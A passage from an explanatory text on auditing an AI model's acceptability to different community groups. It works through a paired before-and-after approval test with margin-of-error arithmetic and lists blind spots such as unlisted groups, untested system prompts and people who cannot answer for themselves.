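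The last step is to retest approval by group after training. The same people should judge the old and new models' answers without knowing which is which, and some of the questions should come from the community itself. Suppose 100 people from C judge both models' answers to a question, and 20 accept the old answer but reject the new one, while 5 do the reverse. Approval has fallen by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the loss is probably real. If the developer had asked two separate samples of 100, the margin would have been about 14 points, and the same fall would barely have exceeded it. The developer should decide before the test how large a fall would stop the release.

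The audit can still miss losses to groups that nobody thought to list, such as converts whose parents follow another faith, or families split between two communities. It helps to let people describe themselves in their own words and to look for clusters of similar objections among people who share no label, but three objections from an unlisted group look much like random noise. Panel members can judge only the answers they see, so they may approve the best one without knowing that a better one was possible. A deployer can also change the model's behavior after the audit with a system prompt that the auditors never tested.

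People who can't speak freely are the hardest to count. For example, if the widow's in-laws fill in the survey for her household, the audit will record her as satisfied.
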